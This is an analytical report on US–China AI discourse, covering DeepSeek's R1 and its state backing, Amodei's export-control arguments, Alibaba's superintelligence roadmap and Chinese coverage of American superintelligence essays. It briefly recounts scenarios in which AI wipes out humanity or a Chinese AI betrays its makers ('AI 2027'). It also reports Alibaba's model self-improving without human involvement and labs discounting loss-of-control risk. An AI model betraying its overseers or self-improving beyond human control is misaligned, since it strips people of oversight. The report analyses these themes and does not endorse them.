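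Officials already knew about DeepSeek. It had signed the December pledge, and on the day R1 came out Liang attended a symposium with Premier Li Qiang. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that Li had asked experts and entrepreneurs there to comment on a draft government report. Liang must have been invited before R1 succeeded, so the leadership was probably surprised by how good the model was. After the release, provincial authorities reportedly began screening DeepSeek's would-be investors and told headhunters to leave its staff alone, and some employees handed in their passports. The government would have had less reason to impose these controls in a hurry if it had planned the release.

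### Amodei's case for export controls

Within days of the release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made American limits on chip sales to China more important, although many people had concluded that it made them pointless.

He began with costs, and argued that labs get better models by spending more on training. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. New ideas reduce the cost of reaching each level, he guessed to about a quarter each year, but labs use the savings to train smarter models and end up spending more. Labs had also just begun to train models to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, so small sums still bought large improvements.

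Amodei argued that V3 was roughly what one should expect. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before V3, and a year's progress would cut the cost to about a quarter. He estimated that V3 was also weaker than Sonnet by a factor of two, so an eightfold saving would be normal. If Sonnet had cost $40 million, a $5 million V3 would be no surprise. He wrote that V3 contained real engineering innovations, but that R1 mostly repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. He considered it new and important that a Chinese company had been first to demonstrate the expected savings.

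He then argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If Chinese companies had them too, China might devote more of its talent and money to military uses and take "a commanding lead on the global stage." If they didn't, only the United States and its allies would have the technology for a time, and they might make their lead last because AI can help build better AI. He said that only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China.

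Amodei argued that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips did not show that the export controls had failed. He thought many had probably reached China before the relevant ban or were still legal to sell. Some were probably smuggled, he said, but $1 billion of trade is much easier to hide than $100 billion.

Amodei's argument about costs is stronger than his argument about policy, even though he gave no exact figure for Sonnet and had an obvious interest in playing down a competitor. Heim and Huang independently judged it too early to call the controls ineffective, because serious restrictions on AI chips had begun only in October 2023. The policy argument depends on a brief lead becoming permanent, which Amodei presented only as a possibility.

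Amodei's forecast about chips has been partly right. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of Shanghai's annual AI conference, cites Chinese practitioners as saying that Huawei's chips were still about two generations behind. But Chinese labs were training their best models largely on recent Nvidia hardware, which they accessed through partners abroad. When ChinaTalk asked Amodei in February 2025 about Chinese firms using chips outside China, he called it a less immediate concern because the United States could cut off access at any time, though he thought the practice would eventually have to stop.

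Amodei wrote that he did not see DeepSeek as an adversary and that its staff seemed to be "smart, curious researchers." He objected to the government they answered to. Some American readers were unimpressed by this distinction. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* presented the choice he offered as one between all-powerful American-owned AI and all-powerful Chinese-owned AI. That summary is harsh but close to accurate, though it omits a footnote in which he said that China should share the benefits of AI in science and medicine, and that his aim was to prevent military dominance.

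### The interview that circulated in China anyway

On February 5 Amodei explained to ChinaTalk how he reconciled export controls with his worries about safety. He argued that neither country could slow down if they were level, but that with a two-year lead the United States might use six months to make its systems safe. It could get that lead by accelerating, but holding China back would leave more time for caution. He thought talks with Beijing were worth trying but would achieve little without overwhelming evidence that AI threatened every country. He said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. He also wanted to ban the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was still legal to sell to China.

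Amodei added that his concern was authoritarian government, and that he would see everything differently if China had taken a more liberal path. His host, Jordan Schneider, joked that the interview was now definitely not going viral in China.

Yiwen's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* found complete translations on WeChat, including the passages on export controls and strategic competition. One WeChat version with the exchange about liberalization disappeared, but others that included it stayed up, and someone posted the whole interview on the video site Bilibili. The removal was evidently not part of a general ban.

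Chinese readers could therefore judge the full argument, and many of the writers Yiwen quotes disliked it. One WeChat account agreed that safety matters but warned against people who use it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony." Another saw a double standard, since Amodei had criticized DeepSeek's safety while inviting its engineers to work in America. Others were flattered. A Weibo user pointed to Amodei's remark that DeepSeek might now be one of the few companies able to train frontier models, and noted that he had called this a milestone.

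The most revealing response came from an investment account, which reduced the interview to three conclusions. The second was that Amodei thought containing China mattered more than AI safety itself. In the interview, he had presented the lead over China largely as a way to gain time for safety. The summary correctly explained that a larger lead would give the United States more time to regulate, so the writer understood how the lead could help but did not believe that safety was Amodei's motive.

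That disbelief is understandable, because Amodei was asking for measures that would hurt Chinese labs, he offered those labs nothing in return, and his own company stood to gain. A complete translation could not remove those reasons for doubt. He later pressed the case again in policy papers and through Anthropic's own rules on Chinese customers.

### A rebuttal and a counter-manifesto

Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* reported that Amodei's essay may have attracted more attention in China than in America. Its author belongs to several WeChat groups of leading Chinese engineers and investors, many of whom thought Amodei was not entirely wrong but had left out important facts, and found the essay small-minded. One wrote that "blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter."

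A Chinese engineer's longer reply, which Geopolitechs published in English, was widely shared. He accepted much of Amodei's technical account, writing that DeepSeek had pushed known techniques to their limits and that the result was the predictable next step for any capable, well-funded team, not a Chinese miracle. He disagreed about the controls, arguing that they might delay Chinese teams but that nobody would monopolize AI. It resembled energy or cloud computing more than nuclear weapons, he wrote, and the knowledge behind it was already spreading through open papers and code.

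The two men disagree less than they seem to, because Amodei needed only to delay Chinese AI through a few critical years, and the engineer conceded a delay. The open question is whether a few years' advantage could become permanent. The engineer asserted that it can't, but he didn't address the reason Amodei gave, that AI would speed up its own development. He also softened the essay for his readers. In his summary, a China with millions of chips means "a long-term AI arms race" for the United States, whereas Amodei had written about Chinese military superiority and a government that violates human rights. The engineer faulted Amodei for not fully acknowledging that DeepSeek could have succeeded without copying OpenAI, although Amodei had explicitly declined to take a position on the copying charge and had taken DeepSeek at its word.

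OpenAI was blunter in a March 2025 submission to the White House science office, which contrasted "democratic AI" with "authoritarian AI" from China. The labels are based on the political system a model's makers live under, which is awkward when anyone can download and alter the "authoritarian" model. Still, they have some basis. In an excerpt that ran alongside Yiwen's report, Colville described asking R1 in Chinese how many children had died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. The model praised the government's rescue effort and gave no number. He found similar behavior in versions that programmers had supposedly "uncensored." But the Indian government planned to run DeepSeek's model on its own servers under its own laws, where Beijing could not change it or switch it off.

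The *Beijing Cultural Review*'s editors reversed OpenAI's labels. Their essay, which Marianne Lu translated and analyzed for Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI, describes an American path controlled by "runaway tech capital." They argue that Silicon Valley investors such as Peter Thiel exaggerate the rivalry with China to win export controls abroad and deregulation at home. They say DeepSeek has shown that progress doesn't require huge capital, and that its cheap open models can serve schools, hospitals and factories. They also say the socialist system behind it can protect society from the technology. They mention OpenAI's lobbying in the final paragraph and say it is already clear which path capital has captured.

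Lu makes clear in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* that these are the views of a magazine's editorial board. Ding called the magazine an influential platform for Chinese liberal intellectuals and found some of the essay's comparisons too crude. His subscribers had chosen the essay by the most lopsided vote he had seen, which suggests more about English readers' appetite for an ideological manifesto than about Chinese readers'. DeepSeek is also a strange example for the essay to use, since a quantitative hedge fund had paid for it with trading profits. The editors and OpenAI each mistakenly treated one unusual company as representative of its country's political system.

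The Chinese editors took openness as the main message of R1, but it mattered little to Amodei, who saw the model simply as the work of a capable Chinese competitor. He told ChinaTalk that his essay would have been almost the same if DeepSeek had kept the weights private and sold access, and that the question of open weights was mostly a "red herring."

### Why DeepSeek gives its models away

The release alone does not show whether DeepSeek was acting from principle, for profit or for the state. An idealist, a business looking for customers and a ministry hoping to undercut American companies could all have published R1 under the same license. The release also did not show that DeepSeek was willing to sacrifice anything, at least if Liang was right that a company loses nothing by publishing. Who paid for DeepSeek and what it has done since are better evidence of its motives.

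In early 2025 that evidence pointed to principle, mixed with a good deal of pride. Xu described a feeling common among Chinese programmers, 开源情怀 (roughly, a passion for open source). They had long used Western software for free and wanted to make something that Silicon Valley would use in return. ChinaTalk concluded at the time that DeepSeek was not a government front, because it worked so differently from state-backed industry.

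The commercial explanation has become stronger since then. In July 2026, minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors leaked online. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang told them most revenue came from business customers, who can download the models for free but pay DeepSeek to run them. He hoped these customers would soon make the company profitable. Other Chinese lab leaders told Graylin that the choice between open and closed models was a business decision, and that they felt no government pressure to close theirs.

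Still, profit doesn't explain everything. Amodei had predicted in 2025 that companies which start with open weights often stop once they need to make money. By August 2026 DeepSeek had released every model since R1 under the MIT License, and Graylin reported that it intended to remain open-weight. That record is much better evidence of its commitment to open weights than Liang's 2024 promise, but it doesn't show caution about dangerous models. According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours.

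The state's role has also grown. In February 2025 Smith called the evidence of government involvement "flimsy" and listed signs to watch for, including state shares with special voting rights, direct funding, privileged access to computing power and large public contracts. The first two have partly appeared. By June 2026 DeepSeek had raised about $7.4 billion from outsiders and Liang himself, at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek reportedly raises $7.4B in funding at $50B+ valuation* (2026). Most investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year lock-up. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports one exception, a state-backed AI fund that invested directly and can vote.

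While the deal was still being negotiated, Fortune (2026) reported that "the check came from the Chinese government" and named a state chip fund as lead investor. The South China Morning Post later reported that the largest backer was Liang, with about 20 billion yuan, or 40 percent of the round. The state was investing, as Fortune said, but Fortune was wrong about who was in charge. This may have changed since, as Sacra, an investment data site, cites a Crunchbase report of a further $15.9 billion in October 2026, although Liang had reportedly paused a new round over the summer because of the leak.

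DeepSeek was releasing open models about two years before the state took a stake in it, so the stake cannot have caused its openness. The influence seems to have run mostly from DeepSeek to the state. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, argues that officials gave openness a larger place in China's AI policy after DeepSeek's models succeeded, and that Xi Jinping's speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 completed the shift. Western readers who now call Chinese open models an instrument of state policy are partly right about 2026, but that description did not fit R1's release in January 2025.

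DeepSeek's policy of open release may not last. The same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models and had met with companies about restricting foreign access to the best ones. Graylin could not tell whether the labs had not yet heard about the plan, the government was divided, or the plan was narrower than it sounded. If Beijing does impose such limits, DeepSeek's next release will show how much control Liang still has over whether to release models openly.

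## Alibaba's superintelligence plan of September 2025

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, also makes Qwen, a family of AI models that competes with DeepSeek's. On September 24, 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu (吴泳铭, Wu Yongming), gave a 23-minute speech titled "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" at the Apsara Conference in Hangzhou. The conference began as a meeting for developers who use Alibaba's cloud, and the company presents its new models, chips and data centers there every year.

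### The speech

Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) has the full text in English. Wu called AGI inevitable but only a beginning, because AI would then become artificial superintelligence (ASI) and improve itself. He expected AGI to free people from 80 percent of routine work, and ASI to produce "super scientists" who could find new medicines and clean energy and make interstellar travel possible.

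Wu described three stages on the way to superintelligence. In the first, models learn from people by training on the text accumulated on the internet. In the second, where he placed the industry in 2025, they assist people. A person sets a goal, and the model breaks it into steps, writes code and operates other software or machines. In the third, AI surpasses people. Wu thought this would require raw data from the physical world. A carmaker planning next year's model relies on customer surveys, he said, while an AI with all the data from the vehicles themselves could design a far better car. It would also require self-learning, in which models build their own training systems and upgrade their own architecture. After that "singularity," he said, technology would advance faster than anyone can imagine.

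The second half of Wu's speech was a sales pitch. He said large models would replace today's operating systems, and Qwen would be the "Android" of the AI era. The models would run on enormous cloud platforms. The world might have only five or six of these, and Alibaba clearly meant to be one of them. Wu said the company was carrying out a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure, "with more to follow." He expected its data centers to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. He asked how people would live alongside ASI and said Alibaba was optimistic, but he didn't discuss how anyone would keep such a system under control.

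The 380 billion yuan is weak evidence that Alibaba was serious about superintelligence, because a cloud company with no interest in superintelligence would have had good reason to spend the same money. Alibaba had announced the spending seven months earlier, according to Ye Xiaodan's (2026) report for the Chinese business paper National Business Daily, *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时*. In the remarks Alibaba (2025) published from that February's earnings call, Wu justified the spending by customers' demand for computing and never mentioned AGI.

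### How the speech reached American readers

Afra Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, published an essay and a translation the same day. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) she called Wu China's first ASI evangelist. Before that, she had seen a "faith gap" in Chinese technology, where people constantly talked about AGI without believing in it. Big companies had also learned to keep quiet after 2020, when Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized China's regulators just before Alibaba's finance affiliate, Ant, was due to go public. The listing collapsed, and a campaign against large internet companies followed. Wang thought DeepSeek's success had restored some of the industry's confidence, and that Wu's speech might signal a wider change of mood.

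But she was skeptical of much of what she had seen in China. During her five weeks there, she had come across a "DeepSeek AI air conditioner" that looked like any other, and a professor at a half-empty AI campus in Shanghai had told her, "It's just real estate." ChinaTalk reran the essay as *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025). "AGI-pilled" is slang for having come to believe in AGI.

The story reached a much larger audience on October 4 through NBC News (2025), in *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. Its reporter, Jared Perlo, interviewed Wang, and his quotations from Wu match her translation word for word. Both have AI "march toward ASI," where Geopolitechs has "move toward." Wang introduced her version as the complete speech, but it is much shorter than the Geopolitechs text. It leaves out the prediction of five or six clouds, the tenfold rise in energy use and most of the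 product news, which makes Wu sound more like he is predicting the future of AI and less like he is selling products.

Perlo's other interviewees corrected that impression. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk said Wu had based his vision of AGI and ASI directly on Alibaba's business model. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment found the grand goal notable but said that "in reality, they're selling cloud services."

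The article also called Alibaba the first established Chinese tech giant to invoke AGI and ASI explicitly. That may be true of ASI, but not of AGI. In February, Wu had told analysts that "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI," as Fortune (2025) reported at the time, and Alibaba had called AGI its "primary objective" on its website.

In its headline, NBC attributed one company's speech to China as a whole. Helen Toner of CSET was more careful in the article itself. She said that some Chinese researchers and some parts of the government had long been interested in AGI and superintelligence, though the interest came mostly from smaller startups such as DeepSeek. She was objecting to recent Western commentary that China cared only about applications. A few weeks earlier, The Wall Street Journal (2025) had run an article whose headline suggested that China's different vision for AI might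 be the smarter one.

### How a forecast became a state goal

Matthew Johnson drew the strongest conclusion, in the Jamestown Foundation brief on AGI in Beijing's strategy. He quoted Wu as saying that "AGI is a certainty … the ultimate goal is ASI," and took the statement, together with DeepSeek's R1, as a sign that the party-state now considered AGI attainable and necessary.

Neither English version of the speech contains the words "ultimate goal". In the passage on AGI and ASI, Wu predicted where the technology was heading and didn't say whose goal it was. Johnson cited a Chinese business site. *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争* (Li Wenyao, 2025), a report for Huanqiu, the website of the Chinese-language *Global Times*, contains a similar phrase. It is the reporter's paraphrase and describes the goal as Alibaba's (阿里的终极目标).

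Chinese reporters presented Wu's forecast as Alibaba's ambition, and Johnson then presented that ambition as the state's view. The reporters' reading is fair, since Wu did say that Alibaba was investing to "welcome the era of ASI." But Wu mentioned neither the party nor any government plan, so nothing in the speech supports Johnson's reading.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued the opposite in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, written for The Wire China. He called the story of an escalating race to AGI powerful but misleading, and contrasted China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

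The best evidence for this view is the government's "AI+" plan, which doesn't mention AGI. Sheehan, whom Wang quotes, observed that the plan contains little about frontier AI of any kind and is mostly about using technology at roughly today's level to serve the party's economic, social and political aims.

Johnson replies that frontier research and wide use of AI are two halves of one strategy. He is most convincing about institutions and money. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new institute for AGI. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI," and in April 2025 Shanghai started a program covering several kinds of AGI research.

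He is less convincing on the central government. He describes an industry ministry meeting in June 2025 as the moment when AGI entered national industrial strategy. But the phrase he quotes, 通用大模型, means general-purpose large models, as opposed to models for particular industries. He also reads Xi Jinping's 2018 speech on AI as a blueprint for AGI, but concedes that Xi never used the term in it. Xi did urge the Politburo in 2025 to "win the advantage" in AI. That is competitive language, but it covers everything from chips to factory software.

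Some of the dispute comes from comparing a country with companies, as the headline in The Wire China does when it sets China against "U.S. companies." The contrast between Chinese and U.S. companies is much smaller, since both Liang Wenfeng and Wu have named AGI as their goal. The claim that China isn't racing to AGI fits the central government's published plans well, but it fits some of the country's leading labs badly.

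### What Chinese labs mean by AGI

The labs may also mean something more modest by the term. After the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin reported that Chinese labs define AGI as "smart enough to do human work," not as a conscious or godlike system, and regard it as one long-term goal among several. He suspected that this difference contributes to misunderstanding on both sides. He also found that the labs gave little priority to the risk of losing control of AI, which makes sense if they imagine AGI as a very capable employee.

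This is one visitor's summary of his conversations, and "one goal among several" conflicts with Wu's "first and foremost goal." But the definition closely matches Wu's own. According to PYMNTS's *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Spending in Pursuit of AGI*, Wu told analysts in February 2025 that the standard for AGI was AI that can replace or achieve 80 percent of human capabilities. He added that wages make up about half of world GDP, so AGI could influence or even replace that half.

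Wu used the term AGI even more loosely at a conference in Wuzhen six weeks after the Hangzhou speech. *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (Zhang, 2025), a report on TMTPost's English site, says that he called the middle stage AGI instead of "autonomous action" and said the industry was already entering it. By that standard, a model that can use tools and finish a job is close to AGI.

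Wu says in the speech, "Achieving AGI — an intelligent system with human-like general cognitive abilities — now appears inevitable." The meaning of this sentence depends heavily on how AGI is defined. If AGI is AI that can do human work, Wu is telling his customers that software will soon take over many office tasks and that they will need a lot of computing power to run it. Several countries can have such software at once, just as they all have electricity, and the first to get it gains no lasting advantage.

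Many people in California share Amodei's expectation that AGI will speed up its own development, so a short lead could become permanent. When a Chinese executive calls AGI inevitable and promises ever more spending, readers with that expectation see someone entering a contest that may have only one winner, and they see chip controls as more urgent.

The two camps disagree less about the definition of AGI than about what they expect to happen next. OpenAI's charter, for example, also defines AGI by its ability to do economically valuable work. The modest reading covers only what Wu said about AGI. His third stage, which includes self-improving models and a singularity, is much like OpenAI's vision, and American readers who took it as a claim about superintelligence were right.

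### Coverage in China

Chinese reporters covered superintelligence at length but treated the speech mainly as business news. Huanqiu's headline paired Wu's route to ASI with Alibaba's position in global competition, and the rivals in the article are mostly companies and products, such as Google and GPT-5. Li Wenyao explained the three stages accurately, then wrote more about Alibaba's models, chips and cloud. She also quoted the company's technology chief, Zhou Jingren, on obstacles to self-improving AI, such as access to raw data. The American coverage left out his comments.

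Her report made Wu sound more reassuring than he had been by saying he believed AI would not replace people. The English transcript has no such statement, and in February he had talked about replacing up to half of world GDP. KrASIA (2025), which carried 36Kr's report in English, instead reported the change of target, describing Alibaba's strategy as ASI rather than AGI.

The word "superintelligence" has since spread well beyond Alibaba, often in a more cautious tone. In February 2026 a *People's Daily* commentator interviewed the scientist Zeng Yi about why safety should come first. The English version, *Superintelligence development* (Jin, 2026), is subtitled "Better slow than sorry." For the 2026 Shanghai conference, scholars at Fudan University prepared a report on risk and ethics "in the Age of ASI."

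### What Alibaba has done since

Alibaba has kept up its spending. Ye reports that it had invested 190 billion yuan by the middle of 2026, half the planned sum in a little less than half the planned time. At the Apsara Conference that September, Wu set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032. Goldman Sachs put the existing capacity at 5 or 6 gigawatts. In August Wu had given investors a commercial reason for the spending, saying that every way of making money from AI depends on data centers and that Alibaba could gain market share quickly only by building them. In March the company had formed a new AI group under Wu and named it Alibaba Token Hub, after the units of text that cloud companies charge for.

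The same conference produced the first technical evidence that Alibaba was working toward Wu's third stage. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (Li Xinma, 2026), a report for the technology site DoNews, presents recursive self-improvement, in which a model finds its own weaknesses and designs experiments to fix them, as the path to superintelligence. Qwen3.8-Max had run for more than a month without human involvement and completed 33 rounds of improvement. Its score on an independent index of model ability rose from 40 to 45, although Alibaba gave part of the credit to other training techniques. Companies that only want to sell computing power have less need for this research, so it is better evidence of Alibaba's aims than the data centers are.

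Foreign readers could easily miss Alibaba's superintelligence aim. DoNews quotes Alibaba as saying that its later models, with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, are meant to handle longer and more complex tasks and "advance toward ASI" (向ASI迈进). The company's English press release, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), describes the self-improvement run and gives the size of the future models, but omits that aim from the passage about them. ABC News' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026) put the chip first. Chinese commentators also had commercial matters in mind. A contributor to TMTPost saw Wu's new measure, the total amount of thinking that machines do, as a successor to the sales volume Alibaba used to judge its online shops by.

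## American essays on superintelligence in the Chinese technology press

Chinese technology sites had been summarizing American essays on superintelligence for more than a year when Eddie Wu gave his speech in Hangzhou. In May 2026, AI Frontiers published a study by Calvin Duff of 61 mainland Chinese articles about four such essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. Most claims about how one country reads the other's AI debate depend on only a few quoted articles.

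### The four essays

In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed an American AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project. In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he warned that China could still compete and that the free world's survival was at stake.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) that states may be able to deter one another from developing superintelligence. They were thinking mainly of the United States and China.

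"AI 2027" (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario with dated events in which a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, races a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. Chinese spies steal an American model during the race. In one ending AI wipes out humanity, and in the other a small American committee gets its AI under control just in time and makes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

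In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei sorted the dangers of powerful AI into five groups, including systems with hostile aims of their own and mass unemployment. He put the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, and wanted the United States not to sell it chips, chipmaking tools or data centers.

Of the four essays, only Amodei's offers much evidence of a lab's intentions, because he was the only author running a frontier lab at the time. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and he later founded an investment fund, according to Aalborg University, which assigns his essay to its students. Kokotajlo had also left OpenAI. Hendrycks heads a safety nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, and later moved to Meta.

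### What Duff counted

Duff is a British diplomat on sabbatical who studied Cantonese and written Chinese for two years before a posting to Hong Kong, according to the biography AI Frontiers published with his study. He collected and analyzed the articles during a fellowship at GovAI. He recorded, among other things, whether each article took a position on the essay and whether it mentioned competition between the United States and China. But he didn't explain how he searched for the articles or what rules he used to classify them, and he didn't list them, so nobody else can repeat the count.

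| Essay | Chinese articles | Estimated readers | Mention US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | No separate figure |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | No separate figure |
| "AI 2027" | More than 20 | More than 1 million | 60 percent |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | More than 20 | More than 1 million | 18 percent |
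| All four | 61 | | 43 percent |

These percentages describe small groups. If Duff counted each article once, the two most popular essays had about 42 articles between them, so 60 percent is about a dozen articles and 18 percent is about four. That leaves roughly ten mentions among the 19 articles on the other two essays, or about half. Reclassifying two of the articles on Amodei would change his figure by nine points. A few such changes wouldn't close the gap between 60 and 18 percent, but the exact figures aren't reliable.

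Duff took the rise in coverage as a sign of growing Chinese interest in very powerful AI, perhaps partly because of DeepSeek's success in early 2025. But the rise wasn't steady. "Superintelligence Strategy" came out in March 2025, soon after R1, and attracted the fewest articles of the four.

Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The busiest discussions were on the forum Zhihu, where threads on Amodei's essay reached nearly 280,000 views. Duff found the best articles on the WeChat accounts AI Era and Synced. Financial sites such as Sina Finance and Xueqiu covered all four essays. State-affiliated organizations covered the essays much less. *The Paper* carried articles on "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy."

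Of the 61 articles, 85 percent were neutral in framing, by which Duff meant only that they took no position on the essay. He called the overall pattern one of "serious, sympathetic engagement," but a business site that paraphrases a famous executive without comment may agree with him or may just want to publish before its competitors. The evidence of sympathy is in Duff's examples. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, AI Era published an earnest summary that called him "gentle and elegant." A Zhihu user wrote, "We are now seconds before this car goes out of control," and complained that the passengers in the back were still discussing where to eat. Some readers were clearly moved, though the study can't show how many.

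Most of the coverage was neutral, which suggests that nobody was organizing a campaign against these authors, at least until the spring of 2026. The hostile coverage of Amodei came in September of that year.

### From one changed word to a different ranking

The omissions vary widely. A Chinese headhunting firm's translation of Amodei's essay replaced "CCP" with "large state entities." The outlet 硅星GenAI wrote about "misuse for seizing power" in general terms, without mentioning the Chinese government. The second example is weaker because the phrase is Amodei's own name for the risk, and a short summary of five risks may contain little more than their names.

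Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a large financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation. Duff reported that it omitted only the paragraph singling out the CCP. In that paragraph, Amodei wrote that China was the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, that its government had already used AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs, and that it had the clearest path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare."

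Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026) omits more of Amodei's essay. This version is dated January 29 and appears in English on a broker's website. Amodei listed four ways AI could strengthen autocracies. The version leaves out the entry on surveillance and a remark about TikTok as party propaganda aimed at children. The entry on strategy still refers to "the three aforementioned strategies," although only two now come before it.

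Wallstreetcn's version also changes the passage on chips. Amodei objected to selling the CCP the means to build a totalitarian state and possibly conquer the United States. The Wallstreetcn text describes chips as the biggest bottleneck for powerful AI and calls blocking them effective, but omits the buyer. Readers have to infer who it is from a later passage, which describes China as several years behind in making advanced chips and argues that nobody should give its AI industry a boost.

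The most damaging deletion is in Amodei's list of the actors he feared. He ranked them "in order of severity," with the CCP first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies. The translation keeps the words about severity but omits the CCP, so the list starts with democracies. A Chinese reader would wrongly conclude that the head of Anthropic regards democratic governments as the greatest danger.

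Yet the translation kept other politically awkward passages. It still describes Taiwan as a democracy under attack and suggests that people may not be able to accept dictatorship once AI is powerful. But in the section on seizing power, every sentence that named the CCP is either missing or no longer names it. The cuts look more like the result of searching for a dangerous term than an attempt to remove Amodei's argument. A translator, an editor or the broker's site could have made them. If Duff read this version, he understated the cuts.

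### The earlier study of "AI 2027"

Two users of the forum LessWrong, jeanne_ and eeeee, had noticed the same habit a year earlier. In *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025), they described nine items from the first days after the scenario's release on April 3, 2025. Their sample is tiny, but they noted what each item kept and dropped, which is more useful than a percentage for understanding how the coverage cut the scenario.

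AI Era published an article about *AI 2027* on WeChat less than a day after the scenario came out, and Sina Finance and *The Paper* republished it. The article reduced the scenario to eight dated events, from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to humanity's last months of control in December 2027. None of the eight mentions China. A writer on Tencent News kept the line about China waking up to AGI in mid-2026, and joked that China had already woken up ahead of schedule, but left out the rivalry between China and the United States.

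Smaller outlets were often more candid than larger ones. The blogger Liu Wei's account of "AI 2027" included the Chinese spies who steal American models and the Chinese AI that betrays its makers, though he called China 东大 ("East Big"). The most faithful retelling presented the scenario as science fiction and included even the material on Taiwan. It had 24 views two weeks after it was posted.

By a generous count, five of the nine items discuss the US-China race at least briefly, which is close to Duff's 60 percent for the same essay. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both studies include AI Era's article. Several writers also gave the length of the 71-page scenario as 76 pages, so they were probably copying from one another. If the writers of Duff's 61 articles did the same, one cautious editor could be responsible for many of the omissions.

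The LessWrong post found little public interest in "AI 2027," whereas Duff later estimated that it had more than a million readers. The difference is partly due to timing, since the post looked mainly at the first four days. The exception in its sample was a Zhihu thread with 155,480 views, where people responded to the passages that other outlets had cut. Many commenters objected to the portrayal of China as an antagonist. Some suspected that "AI 2027" was meant to influence American policy, and one asked why "former OpenAI people hate China" when so many of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants.

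### Caution, or what readers want

Both studies consider self-censorship by writers and editors more likely than state instructions about what to cut. Duff added that their readers may care more about new technology than about geopolitics. He thought both factors had hurt "Superintelligence Strategy". He also noted a second wave of articles about "Situational Awareness" a year after its publication, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was doing well. Readers of those articles presumably wanted to know how Aschenbrenner had made money.

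Neither study includes interviews with the editors, but some of the cuts are informative in themselves. Lack of space could explain AI Era's short timeline, and lack of interest could explain a summary that goes straight to jobs and bioweapons. Neither reason explains why a translator would replace "CCP" with "large state entities," which is longer and duller, or why Wallstreetcn made its cuts while keeping long passages on the labor market and philanthropy and plenty of geopolitics. Fear of trouble explains those two cases much better.

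The gap between 60 and 18 percent is harder to interpret. Rivalry with China drives the plot of "AI 2027," so a summary can't easily leave it out. In Amodei's essay, China matters mainly to one of the five risks and to the conclusion, so an 800-word summary might omit it for lack of space. But Amodei also accused the party directly, while "AI 2027" makes its accusations through a story about an invented company, which a nervous editor would find easier to print. Both explanations predict the gap, so the gap doesn't show which is right.

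Duff had no count of American coverage to compare with his figures. If American summaries of Amodei's essay also usually left out China, there would be less reason to attribute the Chinese omissions to censorship. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) began with superhuman AI and "civilization-level damage," and AI Era began in much the same way.

One reader of the LessWrong post suggested another motive for cutting the theft story, which is that the editor may have wanted people to take the warning about AI seriously. In this reader's view, stories of Chinese labs stealing American models sound to Chinese readers like more abuse of their country, so they stop reading before they reach the warning.

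Some omissions may have no political motive. A user of the video site Bilibili posted 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast with two "AI 2027" co-authors, ending before a chapter called "Race with China." In their post, jeanne_ and eeeee interpreted this as an editorial preference. But the excerpt consists of the first four chapters, and the missing part also includes a harmless chapter on whether superintelligence could transform science. The user might have stopped there because they were tired of adding subtitles.

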